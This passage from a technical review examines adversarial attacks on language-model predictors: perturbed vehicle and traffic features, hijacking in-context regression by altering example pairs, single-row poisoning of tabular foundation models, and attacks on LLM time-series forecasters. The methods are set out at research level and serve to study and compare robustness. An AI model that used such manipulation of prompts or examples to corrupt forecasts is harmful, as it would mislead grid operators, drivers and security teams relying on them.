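Wang and Liu's version of the model is less accurate than Peng and colleagues' original. Peng and colleagues reported a sideways error of 0.21 m at four seconds for their model with written reasoning, compared with 0.52 m for Wang and Liu's version before any attack. The two test sets differ, but a gap this large suggests that the attack might not do the same damage to the original.

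The search also seems to need information a real attacker would not have. Wang and Liu describe its objective as the distance between the predicted trajectory and the true one, which is four seconds in the future. A live attacker could instead push the prediction away from the clean forecast, but this would sometimes reduce the error, as in the load example in the first section.

Time is another obstacle. Peng and colleagues report that their model took 26.7 seconds to process 32 scenes together, compared with about a hundredth of a second for two conventional neural predictors. Differential evolution has to finish one round before starting the next, so the search would almost certainly take longer than the four seconds. Wang and Liu acknowledge the computation time and suggest preparing perturbations in advance.

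Wang and Liu didn't attack a conventional predictor, so we can't tell from their experiment whether writing numbers as text made the model more vulnerable. The closest comparison is *DTP-Attack* (Li, Yan and colleagues, 2026), which targets two neural trajectory predictors, Trajectron++ and Grip++. It alters the recorded path of the vehicle whose future the model predicts, uses about 1,000 queries per scene and raises the average error to between 1.9 and 4.2 times its value without the attack. In Wang and Liu's experiment, the ratio was 1.3.

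These ratios do not show that the LLM predictor is more robust. *DTP-Attack* changes a whole path instead of one number about a neighbour, and it uses different datasets. It also searches for the smallest change that pushes the error past a preset limit, so the ratio depends largely on that limit.

### Borrowing a gradient from a tree model

The network-traffic classifiers take flows as input. A flow is a record summarising a connection between two computers, with details such as its duration and the number of packets and bytes sent each way. Li's software converts each flow into a short description, with phrases such as "1024B out, 512B in", and prompts the language model to name the type of traffic. The attacks targeted seven language models with 3.8 to 32 billion parameters, a boosted-tree model called LightGBM and a three-layer neural network. The flows came from five public datasets.

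An attacker who sends traffic cannot set every number in the record, so Li sorts the features into three groups. The attacker directly controls some, such as the number of bytes sent, and can only influence others, such as connection rates over many flows. The rest depend on the other computer or the network, such as the number of bytes sent in reply. The attack changes only the directly controlled features. Each dataset has 25 to 83 features, of which 14 to 27 are directly controlled.

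This is a transfer attack, in which the attacker trains the surrogate on public data and never queries the target. The main surrogate is XGBoost, another boosted-tree model, and Li uses three algorithms on it:

- PGD takes 20 steps, with gradients from finite differences that nudge each controlled feature by 0.1% of its range.
- The greedy attack tries each feature separately, changes the one that raises the loss most and repeats this up to ten times.
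- Natural Evolution Strategies (NES) works much like SPSA, changing all controlled features at once, but averages 20 random probes and their opposites at each of ten steps.

For the dataset with 20 controlled features, each algorithm must query the surrogate 400 to 420 times per flow. The software then writes the perturbed flow into the prompt, and the attack succeeds if a previously correct answer becomes wrong. An answer that matches none of the classes also counts as wrong.

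The table gives success rates averaged over five budgets, from 1% to 50% of each feature's range. The LLM averages for NES come from Li's results for the individual models.

| Dataset | LLMs, PGD | LightGBM, PGD | Neural network, PGD | LLMs, NES | LightGBM, NES |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| NSL-KDD | 29% | 32% | 1% | 30% | 40% |
| UNSW-NB15 | 29% | 33% | 6% | 34% | 51% |
| CIC-IDS-2018 | 69% | 48% | 22% | 67% | 63% |
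| RT-IoT2022 | 54% | 8% | 1% | 54% | 21% |
| HIKARI-2021 | 31% | 44% | 4% | 31% | 60% |

With PGD, the language models were clearly more vulnerable than LightGBM on two datasets, about equally vulnerable on two and less vulnerable on HIKARI-2021. Li suggests that the controlled features in HIKARI-2021 may align with the thresholds in LightGBM's trees, but did not test this. LightGBM was more vulnerable on three datasets with NES and on all five with the greedy attack, though on RT-IoT2022 both rates were below 1%.

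The language models were still more vulnerable than LightGBM on CIC-IDS-2018 and RT-IoT2022 when Li kept only models with a clean F1 score of at least 70. This restriction matters because weak classifiers might be easier to fool, and the best language model on NSL-KDD scored only 68.

The neural network's low rates are weak evidence of its robustness to an attack designed for it. Li attributes the low rates to poor transfer from a tree model to a neural network. Li also tried a neural network and a logistic regression as surrogates, but only against the language models.

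### How much the gradient contributed

A tree model's output changes only when a feature crosses a threshold, such as 1,500 bytes sent. If that feature has a range of 100,000 bytes, Li's finite difference raises its value by 100 bytes. This moves a flow of 1,450 bytes across the threshold but leaves a flow of 1,024 bytes below it, so the threshold adds nothing to the smaller flow's estimated gradient.

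Rajhans and Khawarev (2026), in *Beyond Gradient-Based Attacks*, show that a model can seem robust only because the attack's gradient estimates are useless. They attacked an XGBoost classifier of phishing links that was 98.1% accurate on clean data. Its average accuracy was 98.0% under a finite-difference attack, which estimates gradients, but 36.2% under an attack that tries random changes and keeps the harmful ones.

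Li's PGD attack starts from a random point within the budget. Where the estimated gradient is zero, the signed step is also zero, so the feature keeps its random starting value. Some of the perturbation may therefore be random noise.

Li's noise control supports this. It compares the attack with random changes to the same features, using LLaMA3-8B and a budget of 15% for both. On RT-IoT2022, the attack succeeded on 61% of flows and random changes on 45%. On HIKARI-2021, the rates were 13% and 9%. Random changes thus succeeded about 70–75% as often as the attack. When the prompt presented the data as JSON instead, the success rate of random changes was slightly higher than the attack's on RT-IoT2022 and 12 percentage points higher on HIKARI-2021.

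Other results support this. NES changes all the features together by larger amounts, so it should cross more thresholds and estimate the surrogate's gradient better. It beat PGD by 8 to 18 points on every dataset against LightGBM, but the two did about equally well against the language models. Raising the budget from 1% to 50% of the range increased the language models' failure rate on RT-IoT2022 only from 47% to 58%.

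Language models may therefore react mainly to how many numbers in the prompt change, and less to the direction or size of the changes. This would also explain why the greedy attack, which alters few features, fooled them on only 0.5% of flows in RT-IoT2022. Li offers a different explanation, that greedy changes exploit details specific to the surrogate and so transfer poorly. Testing random changes to only a few features would help separate the two explanations.

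For regression, this matters more than the success rates, because a 54% success rate cannot be converted into an error in megawatts or metres. If random changes to many numbers are enough to disrupt a language model's output, the random-noise control is just as important in tests on forecasters.

Atif and Ali (2026), in *A Three-Axis Stress Test of LLM vs Classical ML*, tried a different attack on a version of UNSW-NB15. They fine-tuned RoBERTa, a small language model, on flows written as text and compared it with XGBoost. Their attack uses no gradient. It moves each malicious flow part of the way towards the average harmless one:

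$$x'=(1-\varepsilon)\,x+\varepsilon\,\mu$$

Here $x$ is the malicious flow, $\mu$ is the average harmless flow and $\varepsilon$ is the fraction of the distance covered. Both models had F1 scores above 99 on clean data, but at $\varepsilon = 0.5$ RoBERTa scored 94.5 and XGBoost 77.2. XGBoost's lowest score was 61.9, at $\varepsilon = 0.2$, after which it partly recovered, as might be expected of a model built from thresholds. XGBoost's greater vulnerability fits Li's results on UNSW-NB15, where the tree model was slightly more vulnerable than the language models to PGD and clearly more vulnerable to NES.

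The RoBERTa result comes from a single training run, and RoBERTa is much smaller than Li's models. Atif and Ali also kept packet and byte counts as whole numbers, so their attack could not put fractions of a packet into the prompt.

### From feature space to real traffic

*Intriguing Properties of Adversarial ML Attacks in the Problem Space* (2019) distinguishes changing the numbers a model receives (a feature-space attack) from changing the real object behind them (a problem-space attack). Li's attack is in feature space. Freezing the features an attacker can't control makes it more realistic, but the numbers it does change may still describe a flow that nobody could send.

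Li measures the 5% budget against a feature's full range, so the allowed change can be much more than 5% of the original value. If byte counts range up to 100,000, an attacker can add 5,000 bytes to a flow of 1,024, making it almost six times as large. Wang and Liu's 10% budget applies to the value itself and would allow a change of only 102 bytes to the same flow. For a yes/no feature, a change of 5% of the range turns 0 into 0.05, a value that no real record contains.

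Li tested how rounding integer features back to whole numbers after the attack affects the success rate on NSL-KDD, where 17 of the 20 controlled features are integers. Rounding had no measurable effect at a budget of 1%, but it reduced the success rate by 3.6% at a budget of 5% and by 22–26% at budgets of 15% and above.

The range of each feature can explain this result, which is surprising because rounding should remove small changes most easily. With a 1% budget, a count that ranges from 0 to 10 can change by at most 0.1, so rounding restores the original value. A byte count with a range of 100,000 can change by 1,000, and rounding hardly affects that change. The results suggest that counts with a narrow range contributed little to the attack at small budgets and more at large ones.

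Li concludes that the results are reliable at small budgets and somewhat overstated at large ones. But the test covers only the oldest dataset, where language models and LightGBM were about equally vulnerable. On RT-IoT2022, where the two differed most, impossible fractional counts might account for more of the damage. Li also says that counts appear as integers in the prompts where appropriate, but that perturbed counts keep their decimals. If clean prompts contain "5 packets" and attacked ones contain "5.37 packets", the attack changes the format as well as the value.

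Features also depend on each other. If a flow has 10 packets and 1,000 bytes, its mean packet size must be 100 bytes. Li's attack may raise the byte count to 1,500 and leave the mean at 100. The attack in *Probabilistic Robustness-driven Universal Adversarial Perturbations with Explainability*, a 2026 work on another kind of traffic detector, recalculates dependent features whenever it changes the features that determine them. It then shrinks the whole perturbation to fit the budget, which can break the relation again. Suppose the attack has moved the flow to 20 packets, 3,000 bytes and a mean of 150. Halving every change gives 15 packets, 2,000 bytes and a mean of 125, but the mean should be about 133.

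Grini, Taheri and colleagues (2025), in *Constrained Network Adversarial Attacks*, measured how often attacks produce invalid examples. They ran seven standard attacks on a neural network trained on NSL-KDD, without restricting which features could change. Up to 80.3% of the resulting examples broke a rule, for instance by giving a connection two protocols at once. Discarding the invalid examples reduced the severity of most attacks by 52% to almost 100%.

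That reduction overstates how much protection the rules give. Grini and colleagues generated the attacks without the rules and then filtered the results, but a careful attacker would search only among valid flows from the start. The same applies to rounding, because an attacker who knows that packet counts are integers can test integers directly, as with the digit lists in the white-box attacks.

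Vehicles face physical limits too. In Wang and Liu's example, the false speed of 76.89 km/h is plausible for the front car, and nothing else in the prompt contradicts it, because the prompt gives each neighbour's speed and distance at only one moment. However, the vehicle's sensors record a sequence. If both vehicles held their speeds for two seconds, the gap would grow by about 3.8 m at the front car's true speed of 85.43 km/h, but shrink by 0.9 m at the false speed. To keep the speed and distance consistent, the attacker would have to falsify the distance as well, but the budget allows them to change only one feature.

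## Changing the examples from which the model infers the relation

The attacks described so far alter the query, the input for which the model makes its prediction. With in-context regression, an attacker can instead alter the example pairs from which the model infers how the output depends on the input. For example, if a grid operator's software fills the prompt with past temperatures and loads from a database, anyone who can write to the database can alter the examples.

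Vacareanu, Negru and colleagues (2024) show in *From Words to Numbers* how closely a language model can follow such examples. They gave pretrained models 50 examples written as text, with every number rounded to two decimals. In a task where only one of three inputs affected the output, Claude 3 Opus had a mean absolute error of 0.14, compared with 0.12 for linear regression and 2.58 for gradient boosting. A model that follows its examples this closely may also follow them when they are false.

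The main study of this attack uses much simpler models. In *Understanding In-Context Learning of Linear Models in Transformers Through an Adversarial Lens*, Anwar, von Oswald and colleagues (2024) trained small transformers only on linear regression, then altered examples to make the models predict a chosen value. They call this a hijacking attack. A feature attack changes an example's inputs, a label attack changes its output, and a joint attack changes both. The models receive each example as a vector of numbers, so the rounding and tokenisation described earlier do not occur.

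### One altered example in a linear transformer

A standard transformer converts its attention scores into positive weights that sum to one. A linear transformer skips this step, which makes it simple enough to analyse exactly. After training on random linear regression tasks, a linear transformer with one layer predicts

$$\hat y=\frac1M\sum_{i=1}^{M}y_i\,x_i^\top W x_q$$

Here $x_i$ and $y_i$ are the features and label of example $i$, $M$ is the number of examples, $x_q$ is the query, and $W$ is a matrix that the model learns.

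The formula above is the output of a linear predictor for the query after one step of gradient descent from zero weights. At zero weights, the gradient of half the predictor's mean squared error on the examples is $-\frac1M\sum_i y_i x_i$. The matrix $W$, called a preconditioner, rescales the step.

Each label contributes in proportion to $x_i^\top W x_q/M$, which depends on the features but not on the labels. The model therefore cannot discount an example because its label looks wrong. To force an output $y_{\text{bad}}$ by changing the first label, the attacker sets the prediction equal to $y_{\text{bad}}$ and solves for that label:

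$$y_{\text{adv}}=\frac{M\,y_{\text{bad}}-\sum_{i=2}^{M}y_i\,x_i^\top W x_q}{x_1^\top W x_q}$$

Suppose the examples are the pairs (1, 2), (−1, −2), (2, 4) and (−2, −4), the preconditioner is 0.4 and the query is 1. Multiplying each feature by its label gives 2, 2, 8 and 8, which average 5. The prediction is 0.4 × 5 × 1 = 2, which is correct because every pair follows $y=2x$. To force a prediction of 10, an attacker has to raise the average to 25, and therefore the sum to 100. The last three pairs contribute 18, so the first has to contribute 82. The attacker can change (1, 2) to either (1, 82) or (41, 2).

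Anwar and colleagues prove that this works for any target output and any choice of example, at every stage of the model's training. The attacker can keep ordinary features and compute the label, or keep any nonzero label and compute the features. The formula fails only if the denominator is zero, which has probability zero when the features are random.

Altering one example is enough, but the alteration has to be large. A label of 82 is easy to spot among labels between −4 and 4. Altering (2, 4) instead requires a label of 44, because the larger feature gives that label twice the weight. If the attacker changes all four labels equally, each has to move by 13.3. The labels' weights are 0.1, −0.1, 0.2 and −0.2, so if each label can move by at most $\varepsilon$, the prediction can move by at most $0.6\varepsilon$. A limit of $\varepsilon = 0.1$ lets the attacker raise the prediction from 2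 to only 2.06.

Small changes to the labels can move the prediction further when there are more features. With 20 random features and a preconditioner that leaves them unchanged, the absolute weights add up to about 3.5 on average, so the attacker can move the prediction by more than three times the budget for each label. Small changes accumulate in the same way in the 96-reading forecaster, but the theorem concerns unlimited changes to a single example.

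A model with a nonlinear component can learn to ignore outliers. *How Can Mamba Learn In Context with Outliers and Generalize Provably?* (2025) analyses Mamba, an alternative to the transformer, trained on prompts that include outliers. Mamba's nonlinear gating layer gives more weight to examples that are close to the query and free of added outliers.

### Gradient attacks on GPT-2-style transformers

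Anwar and colleagues also trained transformers with the GPT-2 architecture and 2 to 16 layers. Unlike the GPT-2 language model, these transformers process no text. Each prompt contained 40 examples with 20 features each, and the labels had no noise.

No simple formula gives the attack on these models, so Anwar and colleagues used the gradient to find it. They picked some examples at random, set the numbers under attack to zero and took 100 gradient steps to bring the prediction closer to a target, with no limit on how far the numbers could move. The target was the output that a different set of regression weights, orthogonal to the true ones, would give for the query.

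Changing the features of a single example brought the 8-layer model's prediction very close to the target. Label attacks generally had to alter several examples. Joint attacks did slightly better than feature attacks, most noticeably when they altered only one example.

The comparison favours feature attacks, because altering one example's features changes 20 numbers and altering its label changes one. The label attacks may also have stopped too early. Anwar and colleagues ran the same kind of attack on ordinary least squares, which picks the weights with the smallest total squared error on the examples, and again found that changing a single label did much less than changing a single example's features. But the least-squares prediction is linear in the labels, so changing one label can produce any output, as in the linear transformer. With 40 examples and 20 features, a typical label has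 a weight of about 0.16 in the prediction. Gradient descent on such a label, with their 1,000 steps and learning rate of 0.01, would close at most about 40% of the gap to the target. The label attacks on transformers used other settings, but may also have stopped too early.

Longer prompts reduced the attack's effect only when the attacker altered a fixed number of examples. When the attacker altered a fixed share, prompt length made almost no difference. The linear formula has the same property because it divides each example's influence by $M$, the number of examples.

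Adding layers brought no consistent improvement. By contrast, Li, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *On the Robustness of Transformers against Context Hijacking for Linear Classification*, prove that deeper linear transformers are more robust in a setting where the misleading examples have correct labels but lie close to the boundary between two classes. These examples disturb a deeper model less because it takes more and finer gradient steps.

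The real GPT-2 language models showed a similar pattern. The 12-layer model named basketball as Rafael Nadal's best sport after two repetitions of the statement that he is not good at basketball. The 24-layer model needed eight repetitions and the 36-layer model eleven, although the deeper models are also wider. Depth may help against examples that have to be true but not against examples that can take any value.

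### Training on altered examples

Adversarial training made the GPT-2-style models much more robust. For each training prompt, Anwar and colleagues took five gradient steps to construct an attack on the current model, then trained the model to give the correct answer anyway. Doing this for 100,000 training steps after ordinary training worked about as well as doing it from the start for 500,000 steps.

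Models that trained on prompts with three altered examples also resisted attacks that altered seven, especially if the training used feature or joint attacks. Training against one type of attack gave some protection against the others. Feature-attack training helped a lot against joint attacks, as expected, since 20 of the 21 numbers are the same, but only modestly against label attacks. Label-attack training moderately reduced accuracy on clean prompts, while feature-attack and joint-attack training reduced it very little.

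These results are less surprising given how much clean information the prompts still contain. With seven altered examples, the true regression weights fit the other 33 exactly. Any other weights can fit at most 26 examples, made up of 19 clean ones and the seven altered ones. A predictor that chose the weights fitting the most examples would therefore always find the right ones, with no loss of accuracy on clean prompts. Finding them efficiently is difficult, and Anwar and colleagues note that statisticians have made significant progress on robust regression only in the last decade. Real measurements also contain noise, so no weights fit the clean examples exactly and a moderate alteration is harder to recognise.

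The tests used the same kind of gradient search as the training, but with more steps. An attacker with a better search could still find weaknesses.

Other theory also suggests that training on short attacks can protect against longer ones. *Short-length Adversarial Training Helps LLMs Defend Long-length Jailbreak Attacks* (2025) studies attackers who append misleading material to a prompt. For adversarially trained linear transformers, it proves an error bound that grows with

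$$\frac{\sqrt{M_{\text{test}}}}{M_{\text{train}}}$$

where $M_{\text{test}}$ and $M_{\text{train}}$ are the lengths of the appended material in testing and training. By this ratio, testing on seven after training on three (0.88) is slightly easier than testing on one after training on one (1.00). Appending material is a different attack from replacing examples, so the bound does not apply directly to these models.

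### Using an attack on a different model

The same attack can affect two predictors differently even if they agree on clean prompts. The table compares least squares with the linear transformer from the worked example.

| Change to the first pair | Linear transformer | Least squares |
|---|---|---|
| None (1, 2) | 2 | 2 |
| Label attack (1, 82) | 10 | 10 |
| Feature attack (41, 2) | 10 | 0.06 |

The label attack has the same effect on both. The feature attack fails against least squares because the fitted line has to pass close to the distant point (41, 2), so the line is almost flat. No value of the first feature would raise the least-squares prediction above 2.06. With 20 features, the attacker has more options, because a large altered example can flatten the fit in any direction they choose.

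Anwar and colleagues used this idea to investigate which method their trained transformers had learned. They first computed attacks with the formula for the linear transformer. These attacks produced the target output in linear transformers trained in the usual way but not in GPT-2-style models of any depth, so the GPT-2-style models probably don't compute a single gradient step. The attacks still caused large errors in those models, so an attacker who only wants a bad forecast may succeed even with the wrong surrogate.

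Earlier researchers had argued that such transformers learn least squares. When Anwar and colleagues attacked least squares and gave the altered examples to the transformers, the transformers' predictions were similar to those of least squares at some model depths but not all. Feature attacks computed on the transformers produced much larger disagreements. The transformers therefore seem to share some weaknesses with least squares and to have others of their own. With label attacks, only the 12- and 16-layer models disagreed more with least squares when the attack was computed on the transformer, and the 16-layer model behaved unusually throughout.

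Attacks also transferred between models that differed only in the random seed used for training. They transferred well between models with three or six layers, but progressively worse between larger ones. Anwar and colleagues suggest that larger models trained in the same way may learn different algorithms.

Different weights alone would not show that two models learned different solutions, since *In-context learning of solution to simple linear regression task* (2026) notes that a linear transformer can represent the same solution in more than one way. An attack that works on one model but fails on the other is better evidence, because two models that computed the same function would respond identically to every prompt. But the models may use the same basic method and differ only in how they handle extreme inputs. A feature attack on three examples can easily exploit such differences, because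 it can adjust 60 numbers to reach one target. Anwar and colleagues acknowledge that their tests can't distinguish between these explanations.

### Altered rows in tabular models

The formula for the linear transformer does not describe the models used on real tables. In *The Standardization Trap*, Nguyen, Chesneau and Bhan (2026) tested five public tabular foundation models and found that changing one label altered how much the others influenced the prediction. The software for these models also standardises the labels first, by subtracting their mean and dividing by their standard deviation. In the worked example, a label of 82 would compress the other labels from −2, 4 and −4 to −0.61, −0.45 and −0.67, making them hard to tell apart.

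*Targeted In-Context Poisoning of Tabular Foundation Models* (Alparslan, 2026) tests an attack on two such models, TabPFN and TabICL, using 30 classification datasets. The attack replaces one example row, out of as many as 2,400, with a copy of the query that has the wrong label. This flipped 65% of TabPFN's correct predictions and 53% of TabICL's, and three such rows flipped almost all of them. Copies with the correct label flipped almost none, so the false label caused the damage. Predictions for other rows hardly changed, so an operator who monitors only overall accuracy would miss the attack.

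Every value in the false row is ordinary. The attack works because the models rely heavily on rows that resemble the query. In the worked example, where the query is 1, the equivalent attack changes (1, 2) to (1, 4) and raises the linear transformer's prediction only from 2 to 2.2. A predictor that copied the output of the nearest example would predict 4. Alparslan's comparison with trained models fits this pattern, since one false row flipped 98.7% of a random forest's predictions but only 1.8% of a logistic regression's. These results are for class labels, and an attack on a tabular regressor might do more or less damage.

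The choice of row matters more than the number of false labels. In *Attacking Tabular Foundation Models* (2026), flipping 10% of the labels left TabPFN and TabICL more than 99% accurate on network traffic. When 2% of the rows instead paired a chosen pattern with a chosen class, the models assigned that class to every query containing the pattern.

### Pretrained language models with examples in text

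Researchers do not yet seem to have used gradients to choose false numeric examples for a pretrained language model that predicts numbers. The text format would hardly restrict an unlimited attack, because a label of 82 survives rounding and is easy to write. But the attack may not have the same effect, because a pretrained model's predictions also depend on patterns it learned in pretraining.

In *Variable names provide priors*, Ma, Chen and colleagues (2026) measured how false examples compete with these expectations in five models, including Claude Opus 4.5, Gemini 3 Flash and DeepSeek-V3.2. They built tasks from textbook formulas in which two inputs play different roles. For instance, a beam's depth affects how far it bends much more than its width does. At first, the two inputs were equal in all five examples, so the examples did not show which input played which role. In 12 of the tasks,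 they then replaced some examples with ones that followed the formula with the two roles swapped.

They scored the predictions on a scale from +1 (the true relation) to −1 (the swapped one). The scores below are medians across the five models.

| Prompt | No contradicting examples | All five contradicting |
|---|---|---|
| Real variable names | 0.89 | −0.24 |
| Neutral descriptions | 0 | −0.86 |

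Familiar names therefore made the models harder to mislead. In a version with 20 examples, the error for four of the models rose from 17–23% of the true values to 41–49% when every example contradicted the names.

The models differed widely. Averaged over one to five contradicting examples, the names accounted for 81% of Gemini 3 Flash's prediction but only 4% of DeepSeek-V3.2's. Strong expectations make a model less responsive to false examples, but also slower to adjust to true ones that depart from established knowledge.

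For four of the five models, a simple Bayesian model described the shift well. With $k$ contradicting examples, the probability that it assigns to the true relation is

$$P=\frac{1}{1+e^{-(a-kb)}}$$

where $a$ is the support from the names and $b$ is the effect of each contradicting example. The prediction then lies between the values implied by the two relations, however many false examples the prompt contains. In the linear transformer, by contrast, one example can push the prediction as far as the attacker likes. This difference may come partly from the test, because all the false examples had plausible values and nobody tried a label like 82.

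The experiment differs from a real attack in two ways. The remaining examples fitted both relations, so only the names conflicted with the false examples, whereas a real prompt would usually also contain correct examples that contradict the false ones. On the other hand, an attacker would search for the most damaging examples, which Ma, Chen and colleagues did not do.

Examples with correct answers can also mislead a model. *When Correct Demonstrations Hurt* (2026) describes adding irrelevant numbers to worked examples of mathematics word problems. When all the examples contained such numbers, Llama-2-7B's accuracy on the harder problems fell from 50.5% to 28.2%. The 13B and 70B versions did not get worse on the harder problems, although the 70B model's accuracy on the simpler ones fell from 73.5% to 67.1%.

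## How much accuracy is lost, compared with conventional predictors

A grid operator choosing between a language model and a small trained network needs to know which would lose more accuracy to the same attacker. A fair test uses the same data and attack budget for both models. It also includes a noise control, because a model that reacts badly to any disturbance will also look vulnerable to an attack. The two models should have similar clean errors, since the same absolute increase is a larger percentage of a smaller error. If they don't, the absolute errors matter as much as the relative growth.

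The attack should also be about equally strong against both models, but using the same algorithm doesn't guarantee this. In the earlier linear example, a random pattern of signs, which DGA appears to follow, shifts the forecast by the full worst-case amount if the forecaster relies on one reading, but by only about 8% of that amount if it weights 96 readings equally. The first forecaster would look about twelve times as fragile, even if an attacker who knew the weights could shift both forecasts equally far.

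### DGA on language models and trained forecasters

Liu and colleagues made the main comparison by running DGA, their two-query attack, on eight forecasters. Four were language models prompted with LLMTime, and one was Time-LLM, built on GPT-2. The other three were TimeGPT and two conventional predictors, iTransformer (a transformer trained directly on numeric series) and TimesNet (a convolutional network). Every model read 96 time steps and predicted the next 48, and the attacker could change each reading by 2% of the dataset's mean.

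The table shows the increase in MAE, calculated from the published errors. ETTh1 and ETTh2 contain readings from electricity transformers. The last column shows the average increase under Gaussian noise of the same intensity.

| Predictor | ETTh1 | ETTh2 | Istanbul traffic | Weather | Exchange rates | Average | Average, noise only |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 | 17% | 10% | 27% | 24% | 53% | 26% | 6% |
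| GPT-4 | 15% | 22% | 56% | 27% | 31% | 30% | 11% |
| Llama 2 | 3% | 14% | 8% | 10% | 28% | 12% | 6% |
| Mistral | 8% | 13% | 25% | 9% | 11% | 13% | 8% |
| Time-LLM | 23% | 22% | 31% | 53% | 36% | 33% | 7% |
| TimeGPT | 3% | 5% | 1% | 65% | 51% | 25% | 3% |
| iTransformer | 4% | 4% | 4% | 23% | 18% | 10% | 6% |
| TimesNet | 5% | 2% | 2% | 7% | 5% | 4% | 1% |

Liu and colleagues conclude that LLM-based forecasters are generally less robust than the others. In the table, error grew by an average of 23% for the five LLM predictors, compared with 7% for the two conventional ones. In 21 of their 25 results, the LLM predictor's error grew more than that of both conventional predictors on the same dataset. Only Llama 2 on ETTh1 had less error growth than both. TimeGPT, which is not a language model, had the most variable error growth, from 1% on traffic to 65% on weather.

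Llama 2 and Mistral seem only slightly more vulnerable than the conventional predictors. They lost five or six percentage points more to the attack than to random noise, while the conventional predictors lost three or four points more. For GPT-3.5, GPT-4 and Time-LLM, the difference was 19 to 26 points, so the attack exploited a weakness in those three that noise did not. In three of the forty results, noise raised the MAE slightly more than DGA did.

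The absolute errors show what the attack would cost a user.

| MAE, clean → attacked | GPT-4 | iTransformer | TimesNet |
|---|---|---|---|
| ETTh1 | 0.202 → 0.232 | 0.218 → 0.226 | 0.202 → 0.213 |
| ETTh2 | 0.267 → 0.327 | 0.296 → 0.308 | 0.316 → 0.321 |
| Istanbul traffic | 0.779 → 1.214 | 0.995 → 1.034 | 1.022 → 1.047 |
| Weather | 0.048 → 0.061 | 0.053 → 0.065 | 0.042 → 0.045 |
| Exchange rates | 0.152 → 0.199 | 0.151 → 0.178 | 0.184 → 0.194 |

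Without an attack, GPT-4 was more accurate than iTransformer on four of the five datasets, although it had not been trained on their data. Under an attack that used two queries per forecast, it was less accurate than iTransformer on four datasets and less accurate than TimesNet on all five.

The traffic figures should count for less than the others because some of them are inconsistent. An MAE can never exceed the square root of the MSE for the same forecasts, but ten of the fifteen traffic results for the LLM predictors break this rule. One is GPT-4's result under attack, where the MSE of 1.417 implies an MAE of at most 1.190. If that MSE is right, GPT-4's error grew by at most 53%, not 56%. The discrepancy is larger for Time-LLM, whose MAE under attack is 1.328 even though its MSE implies a maximum of 1.077. Without the traffic results, the averages are 21% for the LLM predictors and 8%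 for the conventional ones, so the overall pattern holds.

### What else could explain the gap

iTransformer and TimesNet trained on the full training split, which was half of each dataset. Time-LLM trained on 10% of each dataset, and the models prompted with LLMTime had no training on them. A trained model can learn how much a series normally fluctuates and smooth out changes of that size, while a prompted model must estimate that fluctuation from 96 readings. The gap may come partly from the lack of training, and a small network used on a dataset it had never seen might be just as fragile. Time-LLM's 33% shows that a little training is not enough to protect a model. A better test would fine-tune a language model on the same data as iTransformer and then attack both.

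Differences in the models' error before the attack also distort the comparison. On the traffic data, TimeGPT's MAE rose 1%, from 1.201 to 1.218, and GPT-4's rose 56%, from 0.779 to 1.214, but the two models ended up almost equally inaccurate. TimeGPT's forecasts were already so poor that shifting them may have reduced the error about as often as it increased it.

If an attack moves forecasts in directions unrelated to their existing errors, the MSE rises by the average squared distance they moved, whatever the clean error was. By this estimate, DGA moved GPT-4's forecasts about 1.7 times as far as iTransformer's on ETTh1, 2.4 times as far on ETTh2, 1.4 times as far on exchange rates and about six times as far on traffic. GPT-4's larger relative growth in error is therefore not just a result of dividing by a smaller clean error.

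A difference of a few points between a prompted model and a trained one means little, because it may be due to chance. LLMTime samples its forecasts, so the same input can produce different errors, and the published table gives only one figure per case, with no range. Random noise added to the input appears to have reduced GPT-3.5's MAE on ETTh2 by 8%. It raised Llama 2's MAE on the same data by 15% while slightly lowering its MSE.

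The largest gap in the evidence is that Liu and colleagues used the same weak attack, DGA, on all eight models. They treated every model as closed, although they trained iTransformer and TimesNet themselves and could have computed exact gradients. The comparison shows which models lose more accuracy under DGA, but a stronger attack might rank them differently.

On tabular data, the ranking of models by accuracy lost can depend heavily on the attack. In *A Mechanistic Study of Tabular Foundation Models*, Biloš, Wilson and colleagues (2026) corrupted the example rows given to three tabular foundation models and refitted conventional models on the same corrupted rows. One attack replaced each value with its rank in its column, so that 3, 4 and 900 became 1, 2 and 3, which kept the order of the values but removed the distances between them. TabPFNv2 lost 8 percentage points of accuracy and TabICLv2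 lost 10, substantially more than a small neural network did. The third model, Mitra, lost only 0.4 points because it already converts its inputs to a rank-like form.

Other attacks reversed the result. When Biloš and colleagues stretched the values smoothly, for example by cubing them, the small network lost about twice as much accuracy as the foundation models. It also lost at least as much as the foundation models when they added irrelevant columns or false labels near the boundary between classes. The tasks were classification and none of the models was a language model, but a comparison of forecasters that uses a single attack can equally favour either side. Li's comparison of language models with LightGBM on network traffic also had mixed results.

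### White-box attacks on conventional forecasters

Researchers knew that conventional predictors were vulnerable before anyone attacked an LLM forecaster. According to *Temporally Unified Adversarial Perturbations for Time Series Forecasting*, Mode and Hoque used FGSM and BIM against three kinds of neural forecaster and found that the perturbations transferred between models. Liu, Park and colleagues (2022), in *Robust Multivariate Time-Series Forecasting*, attacked models that forecast several related series together. They made the forecast for one series less accurate by changing a few past values in a small number of the others. In the grid example, an attacker could distort the forecast for one town by falsifying readings from neighbouring towns, and an operator who checked only that town's meter would see nothing wrong.

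Even linear regression is vulnerable. Legashev, Zhigalov and Parfenov (2025), in *Analysis of the vulnerability of machine learning regression models to adversarial attacks*, used a linear model to predict how much a 5G signal weakens on its way to a phone. FGSM raised the MSE by 33%, from 38.5 to 51.4. The attack pushed every prediction upwards. If the clean errors average about zero, as they should with least squares, the rise of 12.9 in the MSE means the predictions shifted by about 3.6 decibels.

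That result also shows why a budget's unit matters. The stated budget appears to be 10⁻¹⁰ for every input, so a shift of 3.6 decibels requires weights whose absolute values add up to about 36 billion. Such weights are possible because one input is the received power in watts, which is tiny. A change of 10⁻¹⁰ may be negligible for the distance in metres but enormous for the power.

Newer white-box results exist for the same two conventional models that Liu and colleagues tested. *Temporally Unified Adversarial Perturbations* requires an attack to change each reading by the same amount in every forecast that uses it, because a reading stored in a database has a single value. Most attacks ignore this restriction. A forecaster that reads 96 hours of data and updates every hour uses each reading in 96 successive forecasts. Standard attacks compute a new perturbation for each forecast, so they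 may raise the noon reading by 1 MW for one forecast and lower it by 1 MW for the next.

The proposed attack, MI-TGAM, makes one change per reading. It adds together the gradients for every forecast that uses the reading and takes a step in the direction of the sum. It takes ten steps and carries over part of the direction from earlier steps, which helps it avoid getting stuck. Each reading can change by up to 10%, and the models predict 96 steps ahead. The table shows the increase in MAE, and its last column gives the average for PGD under the same restriction.

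| Dataset | FreTS | SegRNN | TimesNet | iTransformer | PGD, average of the four |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
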